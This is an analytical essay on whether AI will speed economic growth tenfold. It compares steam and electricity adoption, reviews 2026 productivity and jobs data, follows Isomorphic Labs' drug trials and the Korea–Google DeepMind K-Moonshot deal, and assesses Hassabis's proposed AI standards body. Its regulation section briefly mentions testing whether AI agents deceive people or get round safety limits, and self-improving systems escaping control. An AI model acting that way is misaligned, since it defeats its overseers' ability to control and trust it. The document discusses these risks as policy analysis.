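Thomas Edison built power stations in Manhattan and London in 1881, and about two years later electric motors were driving factory machinery. Yet in 1900 they supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Devine (1983) calculates that their share was about 78 per cent by 1929, which was 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

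In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long steel shaft, and belts carried the motion to the machines. Many owners who bought electric motors kept this arrangement and used each motor to turn a section of shaft. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) explains that the large gains came when owners gave every machine its own motor. Engineers could then arrange the machines on a single floor in the order of the work, instead of along a shaft, and materials moved through the factory faster. Workers could also shut down one department without stopping the rest.

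This required a new kind of factory, and the old ones still worked, so few owners found it profitable to replace them until the 1920s. For about three decades, American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1 per cent a year. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, which suggests a common cause.

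Electricity was only part of that cause. Power became much cheaper once regional companies were no longer controlled by town governments and built large networks. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe. By the 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before, so employers had a strong reason to get more out of each worker. David and Wright think the surge was so large because these changes coincided with the new factories. If they are right, nobody could have predicted its timing from the technology alone.

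Crafts puts the lag between invention and main effect at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. At ten times the speed, those lags would be eight years and four. If we count from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, AI should produce large gains by late 2030 on the steam timeline and now on the electricity timeline. If we count from the transformer in 2017, both dates have already passed. Steam is the fairer standard because Hassabis compares AI with the Industrial Revolution. If he means only AGI, the lag hasn't begun yet.

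### A billion users in under four years

AI has reached its first users faster than either. According to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 1.2 billion people use the company's products each week, about one in seven people alive. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023. PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier. The OpenAI and Gemini figures can't be added together, because many people use both and one figure is weekly while the other is monthly.

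Electric motors took about 17 years to supply just under 5 per cent of American factory power, so "ten times faster", if anything, understates the speed of AI's early adoption. But the comparison favours AI, because OpenAI's users already had phones and an internet connection, while Edison had to build power stations and lay cables.

| Step | Steam in Britain | Electricity in American factories | Language models |
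|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Watt's engine, 1769 | Edison's power stations, 1881 | Transformer, 2017 |
| First use | 35,000 horsepower by 1800 | Under 5% of factory power in 1900 | 1.2 billion weekly users of OpenAI's products in 2026 |
| Reorganisation | Railways and high-pressure engines, from about 1830 | A motor for each machine, 1920s | Begun, mainly in software |
| Main effect on output | 1850–1870 | 1919–1929 | Not visible by late 2026 |

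The number of users is also a poor measure of how much people use AI. Someone who asks for a recipe once a week counts the same as a programmer who runs ten agents all day. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, thinks AI is still marginal in the lives of most people, who mainly use it for amusing pictures and as a better Google search. He accepts that AI compares with the Industrial Revolution as a technology, but thinks society resists change more now than it did then, and that the whole process could take a century.

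Even within one app, better tools can spread slowly. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, hardly anyone was using them, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Usage rose sharply only when GPT-5 began choosing the right model for each question automatically.

An office worker who pastes emails into a chatbot is roughly like the factory owner who attached an electric motor to the old shaft. The work goes a little faster, but the same people still pass the same documents in the same order. Some software engineers have gone further and stopped writing code themselves. Their work may be the best place to look for an equivalent of the redesigned factory.

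### Output and jobs in late 2026

American output per hour worked, outside farming, rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates swing a lot, so one strong quarter is weak evidence of a boom. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports a rise of 2.1 per cent over the year to that quarter, so the other three quarters must have averaged an annual rate of only about 1.6 per cent.

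The yearly figures show no sign of acceleration either. CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* gives productivity growth of 3.0 per cent for 2024 and 2.2 per cent for 2025. Growth was a little faster than it is now between 1996 and 2001, at about 2.4 per cent a year, when American firms were installing computers and going online.

These figures rule out a very large effect of AI on American output so far, but not a moderate one. Steam added 0.38 percentage points a year at its peak. An effect of that size would be impossible to pick out when growth can change by 0.8 points from one year to the next, but one ten times as large would be obvious. Economists have missed a moderate effect before. By the estimates Crafts uses, computers and communications equipment added 0.68 points a year between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever did, yet in 1987 Robert Solow remarked that you could see the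 computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

The evidence on jobs is easier to connect to AI, and it is mixed. In August, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found a similar but milder pattern in France, where permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment.

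Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that Canadian employers also hired fewer young people for jobs that AI barely affects. Something other than AI must explain that part of the decline, possibly interest rates, which central banks were raising steeply when ChatGPT came out. The French comparison between occupations exposed to AI and other occupations accounts for a general slump, but not for one that hit software companies and other exposed employers hardest.

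Still, if AI is starting to replace people, one would expect it to affect young applicants first. A firm that needs fewer juniors can stop advertising for them without dismissing anyone or redesigning anything. Layoff counts will therefore leave out much of the early effect.

Goldman Sachs found 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the around 1.7 million people American employers normally lay off each month. The true number could be higher or lower, since a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or may prefer not to mention it. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its trend, so building AI may so far have created more American jobs than companies say AI has destroyed.

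### Can AGI do the work of adoption?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and predict that it will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products, deciding to adopt them, and spreading them through the economy. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and progress at one stage doesn't remove the limits at the next. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though its costs are well known and better equipment has existed for years.

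They expect slow effects even from rapidly improving AI, so they wrote in their 2025 guide that a breakthrough announced the next day shouldn't make anyone doubt their view. By that reasoning, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't count against them. Their view would be in doubt if output grew rapidly, but so far the productivity figures support it.

The guide extended the argument to AI that improves itself, on the grounds that the main obstacles lie outside the AI system. Narayanan was more careful in a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, less than three months after Hassabis's visit. According to his summary in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he said the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He also said that no laboratory achievement would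 suddenly put everyone out of work.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, not cautious institutions. Its example is Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. The company briefly took it down and then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it to check facts. This is good evidence that many people will use AI long before it is reliable. But hospitals and airlines need permission that Grok's users didn't, and aggressive adopters can speed up an industry only where they are free to compete.

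A stronger reply is that AGI, unlike electricity, could do the work of adoption itself. Electric motors couldn't redesign a factory, retrain its workers or persuade a bank to finance the changes. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason why AI couldn't eventually do anything a person does, including managing other AI systems. OpenAI already sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their work. The supply of these engineers is limited, but an AGI could do their job for every company at once.

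AI could also help people start new companies with nothing to reorganise. Electricity raised productivity most when firms built new factories, and a law firm or an insurer designed around AI needs much less steel and concrete than a factory. If such a firm could offer the same service at a tenth of the price, older firms would have to change quickly or lose their customers. This is the best argument for expecting the change to take a decade instead of a century, and Narayanan and Kapoor's historical examples don't refute it, because no earlier technology could do the planning.

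AGI could shorten only the delays that consist of work. It could write a planning application in a minute, but the council still wouldn't discuss it until next month. Managers may refuse to adopt a system that makes their own jobs unnecessary, and voters may elect people who promise to ban it. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, says it would be wrong to dismiss the view that superintelligence would transform the world very shortly after it arrives. That may be right, but even a system that was very good at persuading people would need permission before it could try to persuade them.

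In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) took a position between the two sides in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect human and organisational change to limit the pace, but they treat each obstacle as removable. Their example is medicine, where AI may discover drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. Hassabis has a drug-discovery company that faces this limit.

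### Waiting for Isomorphic's first trial

Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design medicines with AI. A small-molecule drug usually works by attaching to a particular protein in the body. To find one, companies have traditionally tested libraries of 100,000 to a billion compounds in the laboratory, then spent years adjusting the best candidates so that they dissolve properly and aren't toxic. Chemists estimate that about 10^60 such molecules are possible, so even the largest library contains only a tiny fraction of them.

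Isomorphic's software searches for promising molecules by estimating how tightly each one would bind to its target, which helps chemists decide which to make and test, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) explains. Max Jaderberg, the company's president, says this reduces a search that took years to a few days, according to 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻”* (2026). That makes this one step far more than ten times faster.

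The molecule then has to go through trials in people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the usual figures, which come from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator:

| Phase | People | Main question | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
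| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Is it better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

The three phases of clinical trials together take roughly two to seven years, and about one drug in 16 gets through all of them. Faster computers don't shorten the trials much. For example, to find out whether a cancer drug helps patients live longer, doctors have to wait and see how long the patients live.

新智元 puts the total time for a new drug at about ten years. Suppose four of those years go to finding and preparing the molecule and six to trials and approval. If AI cut the four years to zero, the drug would still take six years, which is only 1.7 times as fast. To be ten times as fast, the whole process would have to take one year, which is as long as the shortest Phase 3 trial alone.

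AI could do more by designing drugs that fail less often. If twice as many passed Phase 2, about one in eight would get through all three phases instead of one in 16. Companies could also test many more candidates at the same time, if hospitals could find enough patients for the trials. Patients might then get several times as many new medicines each year, though each would still take most of a decade. That could be a huge change in medicine, and it is more plausible than a tenfold cut in the time each drug takes.

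People can also change the trials, as Kapoor and colleagues recommend. In 2020 regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, partly because companies ran trial phases at the same time and governments took on the financial risk. But the disease was also spreading so fast that researchers could compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people within a few months, which isn't possible for most diseases. Kapoor and colleagues also ask what prevents drugs from being tested by computer simulation. One obstacle is that regulators would want proof from trials that a simulation predicts what happens in patients.

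Isomorphic's first human trial had not begun by mid-November 2026. 澎湃新闻 reported in October that the company planned to apply for permission and start the trial by the end of the year. On 17 November, when it announced $5 billion of new investment, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive results only from preclinical work, before any human trial. Hassabis spoke then of "driving our first therapeutic programs towards clinical trials". As of October, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI. The closest candidate, zasocitinib, should get a decision in early 2027, but people dispute whether it counts, because its designers combined machine learning with older physics-based simulation.

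If Isomorphic's first trial starts in January 2027 and the drug passes every phase in the shortest usual time, the results will be complete in early 2029, and the FDA will then need months to review them. If the phases take the longest usual time, the trials alone would last until about 2034. On the timetable Hassabis gave in October, AGI would probably arrive before his company's first medicine.

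## What Korea and Google DeepMind agreed, and the safety rules Hassabis proposes

Two months before Hassabis came to Seoul, MSIT's strategy paper of 25 February, *AI시대 과학기술 경쟁력 대도약을 위한 K-문샷 추진전략(안)* (2026), proposed using AI to make South Korean drug development at least ten times as fast and to produce ten blockbuster drugs by 2035. A drug usually takes about ten years to develop, so at that pace one started in 2026 would not be ready until about 2036. The drug target is one of 12 candidate missions in K-Moonshot, the national research programme that Google DeepMind agreed to support in April.

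K-Moonshot also aims to double the productivity of Korean research by 2030. The ministry measures this by Korea's share of the world's most-cited 1 per cent of papers, which it wants to raise from 4.1 per cent in 2023 to 8.2 per cent. This is an odd measure of productivity, because Korea's share would stay the same if AI doubled the output of scientists everywhere.

Other missions include a small fusion plant that generates electricity, humanoid robots for housework and care, and chips for artificial superintelligence. MSIT wants to reserve more than 8,000 GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models, for scientific research. About 2,550 would come from a new national supercomputer, at least 3,000 from other government purchases, and 2,500 from facilities for biology and materials science.

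One mission is to build an "AI scientist". By 2030 it should help researchers form and test hypotheses, and by 2035 it should make discoveries on its own. AGI as Hassabis defines it could already do that, and he forecast AGI by 2031, four years before MSIT's target.

The strategy paper describes the American government's Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025 and aims to double the country's research productivity within ten years. Google was one of 24 companies and non-profit organisations that signed memoranda with the programme in December. K-Moonshot therefore did not result from the Seoul forecast, and Google had already made a similar agreement with another government.

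### What is firm and what is only to be explored

Even the firmest promises in the memorandum of understanding (MOU) depend on goodwill, and the two sides described the agreement differently. The table compares Google DeepMind's announcement with that of Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, as Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT and Google DeepMind Partner on 'K-Moonshot'* (2026) reports it.

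| Part | Google DeepMind's version | MSIT's version | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI campus | Google will establish it in its Seoul offices | The same, as a hub for K-Moonshot | Commitment |
| Safety | Will work with the Korean AI Safety Institute on research and best practices | Joint research on safeguards, further talks on how to test models | Commitment to cooperate, with no set result |
| Joint research | Will begin by exploring it with universities and three biology hubs | Joint research and staff exchanges around a new national centre | To be explored |
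| Internships | Exploring them for Korean students | The two sides will develop opportunities | To be explored |
| Follow-up | Not mentioned | A joint working group, quarterly video calls and a yearly meeting in person | Commitment to meet |

Neither announcement gives a budget or names a first project.

The universities are Seoul National University and KAIST, Korea's leading science and technology institute. Google DeepMind lists five systems that researchers might use, including AlphaFold and AlphaEvolve. AlphaGenome predicts how mutations in human DNA affect the way genes work. WeatherNext forecasts the weather, which could help grid operators plan for wind and solar power. The AI co-scientist is a team of agents that suggests and checks hypotheses. Google DeepMind's closest match to K-Moonshot's needs is its offer of technical advice on fitting this system into the ministry's own AI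 scientist project.

More than 85,000 researchers in Korea had used AlphaFold before the signing. The agreement would therefore add most if it gave Koreans newer models or time with the people who build them. The company says the campus will provide both.

The plans for training are less substantial. Google DeepMind mentions 50,000 scholarships for a basic AI course, but Google had already awarded those. Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, told reporters that the campus would also offer recruitment opportunities, according to Asia Business Daily. That would benefit the people Google hired, but Korea might lose some of the scientists it most wants to keep.

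Neither announcement promises that the Korean institute may test a Google model before its release. MSIT's memorandum with Anthropic, which followed in June, seems more specific. DigitalToday (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute agreed to cooperate on evaluating models and autonomous agents. Nvidia and OpenAI also have agreements with the Korean government, so Google DeepMind is one of four such partners.

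### The campus and the ten researchers

Google plans to turn its existing start-up campus in Seoul's Gangnam district into the AI campus. Asia Business Daily's *Why Google DeepMind Is Building Its First Overseas 'AI Campus' in Korea* says the campus will be about 2,000 square metres and should open in 2026.

The Seoul campus may be the first with that name, but it isn't a new kind of place for Google. Kim called it the first outside the United Kingdom, and The Next Web headlined its report *Google DeepMind to open its first AI campus in the world* (2026). *We're opening the Google AI Center Berlin* (Matias, 2026) had already announced a centre, opened on 5 March, where researchers from Google DeepMind and other parts of the company meet scientists, businesses and politicians.

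At the presidential office, Korea asked for at least ten Google staff to work there. Reports differ on the response. *Google to build AI campus in South Korea, presidential office says* (Kim and Jin, Reuters, 2026) reports that Hassabis said he would consider it. According to Asia Business Daily's account of the briefing, Google agreed immediately. Yi quotes the policy chief as saying both that Hassabis agreed to "actively consider" sending researchers and that he "instantly accepted" the request for ten.

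All these versions come from the same official, and Google DeepMind's announcement doesn't mention the ten. Hassabis probably agreed at once to look into it, and an official eager to announce good news could easily have reported that as a yes. The next day, Asia Business Daily reported only that he had responded positively, and its headline still described the company as "considering" the move. It is also unclear who would come. Reuters reported that the engineers would come from Google's American headquarters, but Google DeepMind is based in London.

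By early December 2026, no opening of the campus had been widely reported, and there was no public list of staff sent to Seoul or of joint projects under way. Google still had until the end of the month to meet its deadline, and scientists could have started working together without an announcement. But after seven months, the publicly known benefits to Korea are still mostly plans.

Changes at Google may have made those plans harder to carry out. When Hassabis gave up daily management in August, Google moved core Google DeepMind researchers to Gemini and AI coding. The researchers included the team whose work won the Nobel Prize, according to 김 (2026), *구글딥마인드, AI 사업 중심 조직 개편…연구소 색채 줄여*. The agreement with Korea relies on AlphaFold and similar scientific systems, and fewer people may now have time to help outsiders use them.

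Ten people would be a small number in any case. On 7 October the American chipmaker AMD announced that it would set up an AI research centre in Korea by the end of the year and hire hundreds of researchers (Hyun, 2026, *AMD to establish AI research center in Korea this year, hire hundreds*). AMD had also agreed its plans with MSIT. Ten of Google DeepMind's best scientists could still be more useful to a university than a few hundred ordinary hires, but only if they came to do research rather than look after visitors.

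### Memory chips and robots

Hassabis also met the heads of Samsung, SK, Hyundai and LG in Seoul, and said publicly that he wanted to start new joint projects with the companies. None of the companies published what they discussed. The Miami Herald, citing industry observers, reports that the likely subjects were memory chips and AI for robots and household appliances.

The observers' guess about memory is a good one. An AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data, so manufacturers put stacks of very fast memory right next to it. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's supply of this memory. Hassabis considers computing power the main bottleneck to AGI, and a laboratory needs memory as well as processors to relieve it. Hyundai owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, and Hassabis says physical skill is one of the abilities AI still lacks.

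The policy chief denied that the president's meeting had anything to do with Google Maps, the subject of a long dispute over detailed Korean map data. No public evidence contradicts him, but Google had several reasons to want good relations with the Korean government that week, and a speech about the importance of the coming years may have helped.

### Basic income at the president's office

President Lee told Hassabis that he had been discussing basic income for more than 20 years, and asked whether its time had come. A basic income is a regular payment from the state to everyone, whether or not they work. Reuters reported that Lee called for a "base wage" for people who lose their jobs to AI, which would be a different and much cheaper policy, but "base wage" is probably a mistranslation of the Korean for basic income.

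Hassabis's reply is known only from the policy chief's briefing. According to the briefing, he said the effect on jobs was hard to predict, but society needed a new economic model and would have to rethink what work is and how to redistribute wealth. He agreed that basic income was needed. He also mentioned two other approaches, in which the state could provide housing, education, transport and health care while keeping some principles of the capital market, or use some of the extra output from robots to support workers.

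The official who said Hassabis agreed with basic income works for Lee, a lifelong supporter of the idea, and so is not an ideal source. Hassabis's own essay on regulation, published in July, only partly matches the briefing. He asks what new economic models would "help everyone thrive in a post-scarcity world", but doesn't answer the question or mention basic income. He adds that technologists shouldn't settle such matters alone. He probably thinks the economy will need new rules, but it is much less certain that he favours the ones Lee supports.

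Korea could afford a basic income much more easily if the ten-times claim proved right. Paying 500,000 won a month to each of its 52 million people would cost about 310 trillion won a year, or roughly 12 per cent of current output. If output doubled in ten years, as in the mildest reading of the claim, the same payment would take about 6 per cent. If output grew by 2.5 per cent a year, the payment would still take more than 9 per cent after a decade.

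Even if the economy grew, the government would still have to decide whom to tax. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink as a share of income, and so would the taxes on them. The government would have to collect more from the owners of the machines, which is roughly Hassabis's idea about robots. Korea could tax a robot in an Ulsan factory fairly easily, but it would find it harder to tax the profits of an American company whose model ran that robot from a data centre abroad.

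Lee and Hassabis apparently left these questions open, and neither side's announcement of the MOU mentions job losses or basic income.

### Korean policy on AGI since April

In June South Korea announced a plan to spend $880 billion on chip factories, data centres and robots. *South Korea AI investment* (Dina, 2026) puts the planned data centres at 18.4 gigawatts. Running constantly, they would use more than a quarter as much electricity as the whole country does now. A government might build on this scale because it expected AGI soon, or simply because it wanted to sell memory chips during a boom, which Samsung and SK Hynix had reason to do long before Hassabis arrived.

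In a speech on 16 July, Lee compared AI to fire and electricity. He said that people may have to live alongside AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence, and that Korea had to lead rather than follow. Hassabis had made the same comparison for AGI in his essay two days earlier, but Lee didn't necessarily take it from him. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was already making it in 2018, and Asia Business Daily's report of the speech doesn't mention Hassabis.

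In the same speech, Lee welcomed official forecasts of 2.6 per cent growth in 2026 and 2.5 per cent in 2027, and credited chips and AI for the improvement. Although he talks about a change of civilisation, his government is planning for ordinary growth in those years. The forecasts don't contradict Hassabis, because they cover years before he expects AGI.

MSIT held a meeting on "The Dawn of the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Era" on 27 August. Money Today's *AI resembling the number one in all fields is coming* describes three talks. Kim Jae-cheol of KAIST spoke about how Korea could get its own top model. He wanted more computing power and data, and suggested that public offices use Korean models so that developers could learn from the results. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, argued that Korea should decide in advance who pays for AI, who is responsible for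 it and who benefits. Lee Min-ho of Yonsei University discussed work, health care and education, and called for measures to protect young people's jobs.

The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, called the AGI era an "inevitable future". But according to the article, industry experts expect AGI in the early to mid-2030s, which is mostly later than the Seoul forecast and well after the date Hassabis gave in October. The meeting seems to have been for discussion rather than decisions. Bae had stood beside Hassabis in April, so the forecast may have helped put AGI on the agenda, but there is no direct evidence of that, and Bae's ministry had been planning chips for superintelligence since February.

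If Hassabis is right, what Korea should do first depends on whether AGI arrives in 2029 or 2035. A country can train its own researchers and build its own model by 2035, but if it has only until 2029, it may have to rely on foreign models. It should then care more about the terms of access and whether its safety institute can test those models.

### A financial regulator as the model for AI

In Seoul, Lee told Hassabis that the world lacked adequate international standards for safe AI. Hassabis agreed, and in his essay of 14 July he proposed that the United States go first.

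Hassabis wants a new standards body similar to FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation. The industry pays for it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. He chose this model because AI companies can pay enough to attract first-rate experts and to buy the computing power that large tests need.

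The new body would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks. A model that reached them would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would share it with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. It would also check whether agents try to deceive people or get round their safety limits. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months. The laboratories would help to write them at first, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass.

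Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The requirement would also cover foreign models and open ones, which anyone can download. Models below the frontier would be exempt. If the risks became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

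In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said independent members should hold a majority on the watchdog's board. He had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other labs, and said the other leaders agreed "at a high level". He hoped the watchdog would be operating before the end of 2026.

### Can the industry's own body stop it?

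A regulator funded by the industry it oversees may be too lenient. FINRA's own review in 2009 found that its staff had missed chances to investigate Allen Stanford, who ran a fraud worth about $7 billion. Hassabis's proposed safeguards, which are the independent majority, federal oversight and, in time, secret tests, would help. But American law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, while Hassabis's body would be voluntary at first, so a company that disliked its questions could stop answering them.

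Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a public agency that could block unsafe models, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Such an agency would have the final word, but it could still rely on companies to understand the technology. The FAA had delegated much of the certification of the 737 Max to Boeing's own staff before two of the aircraft crashed. Either kind of regulator would need independent experts who can check a company's work.

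The 30 days may also be too few. Hassabis wrote "up to" 30 days, so a laboratory could comply by handing over its model a week before launch, although Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) leaves out the words "up to". METR needed eleven weeks for its study of Anthropic, though that was a broader job than testing one model. Google alone released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks this autumn. If all four had counted as frontier models and each had received the full 30 days, the body would have been testing three at once in late October.

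A more serious gap is that the review begins only when a company wants to release a model. Anthropic's faster research depends on how its staff use models inside the company, including unreleased ones. Hassabis warns in the essay about keeping control of systems that improve themselves, and such a system could do harm or be stolen before its developer planned to release it. The slowdown is the only part of his proposal that might apply to such a system, and he doesn't say what would trigger one. Requiring laboratories to report a model once it passes the thresholds during training would close much of this gap.

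The exemption for weaker models could eventually cover dangerous ones. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, or by about January 2028, open models might have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities that no government could control. But he also wants to update the benchmarks that define the frontier as AI improves. If the thresholds rise too, a model that counted as frontier in 2026 could be exempt in 2028, though it would be just as useful for making a weapon. The body could avoid this by keeping a fixed limit for dangerous abilities. Exempting start-ups and universities is still sensible for most of what they build, and it partly addresses the suspicion that Google wants rules only large companies can afford.

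Slowing down would be the hardest part to organise. Rivals who agree to delay their products risk breaking American competition law, so the government would have to approve the agreement. A Chinese laboratory could ignore the agreement as long as it didn't need American customers. At Davos, Amodei gave this kind of competition as his reason for not slowing down on his own. A body with federal backing would at least let the American companies stop together. Semafor notes that the proposal came after "Plan A", a blueprint by influential researchers that calls for international coordination to delay superintelligence. Hassabis would slow development only if it became necessary.

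### What has come of the proposal

The American government had started to intervene before Hassabis published his proposal. In June it used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted customers until officials had tested it. Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call" and showed that Washington needed something more robust than improvised orders.

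The voluntary stage of his plan also resembles one the Trump administration had already announced. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), a June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the article calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

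So part of what Hassabis asked for exists, but the government runs it and outsiders can't see how. An independent board that published its methods would be a clear improvement, but his target of the end of 2026 leaves less than four weeks to set one up. If the board opened in January 2027 and needed a year to show that its tests worked, passing them could become compulsory in early 2028, only about nine months before the earliest date he now gives for AGI.
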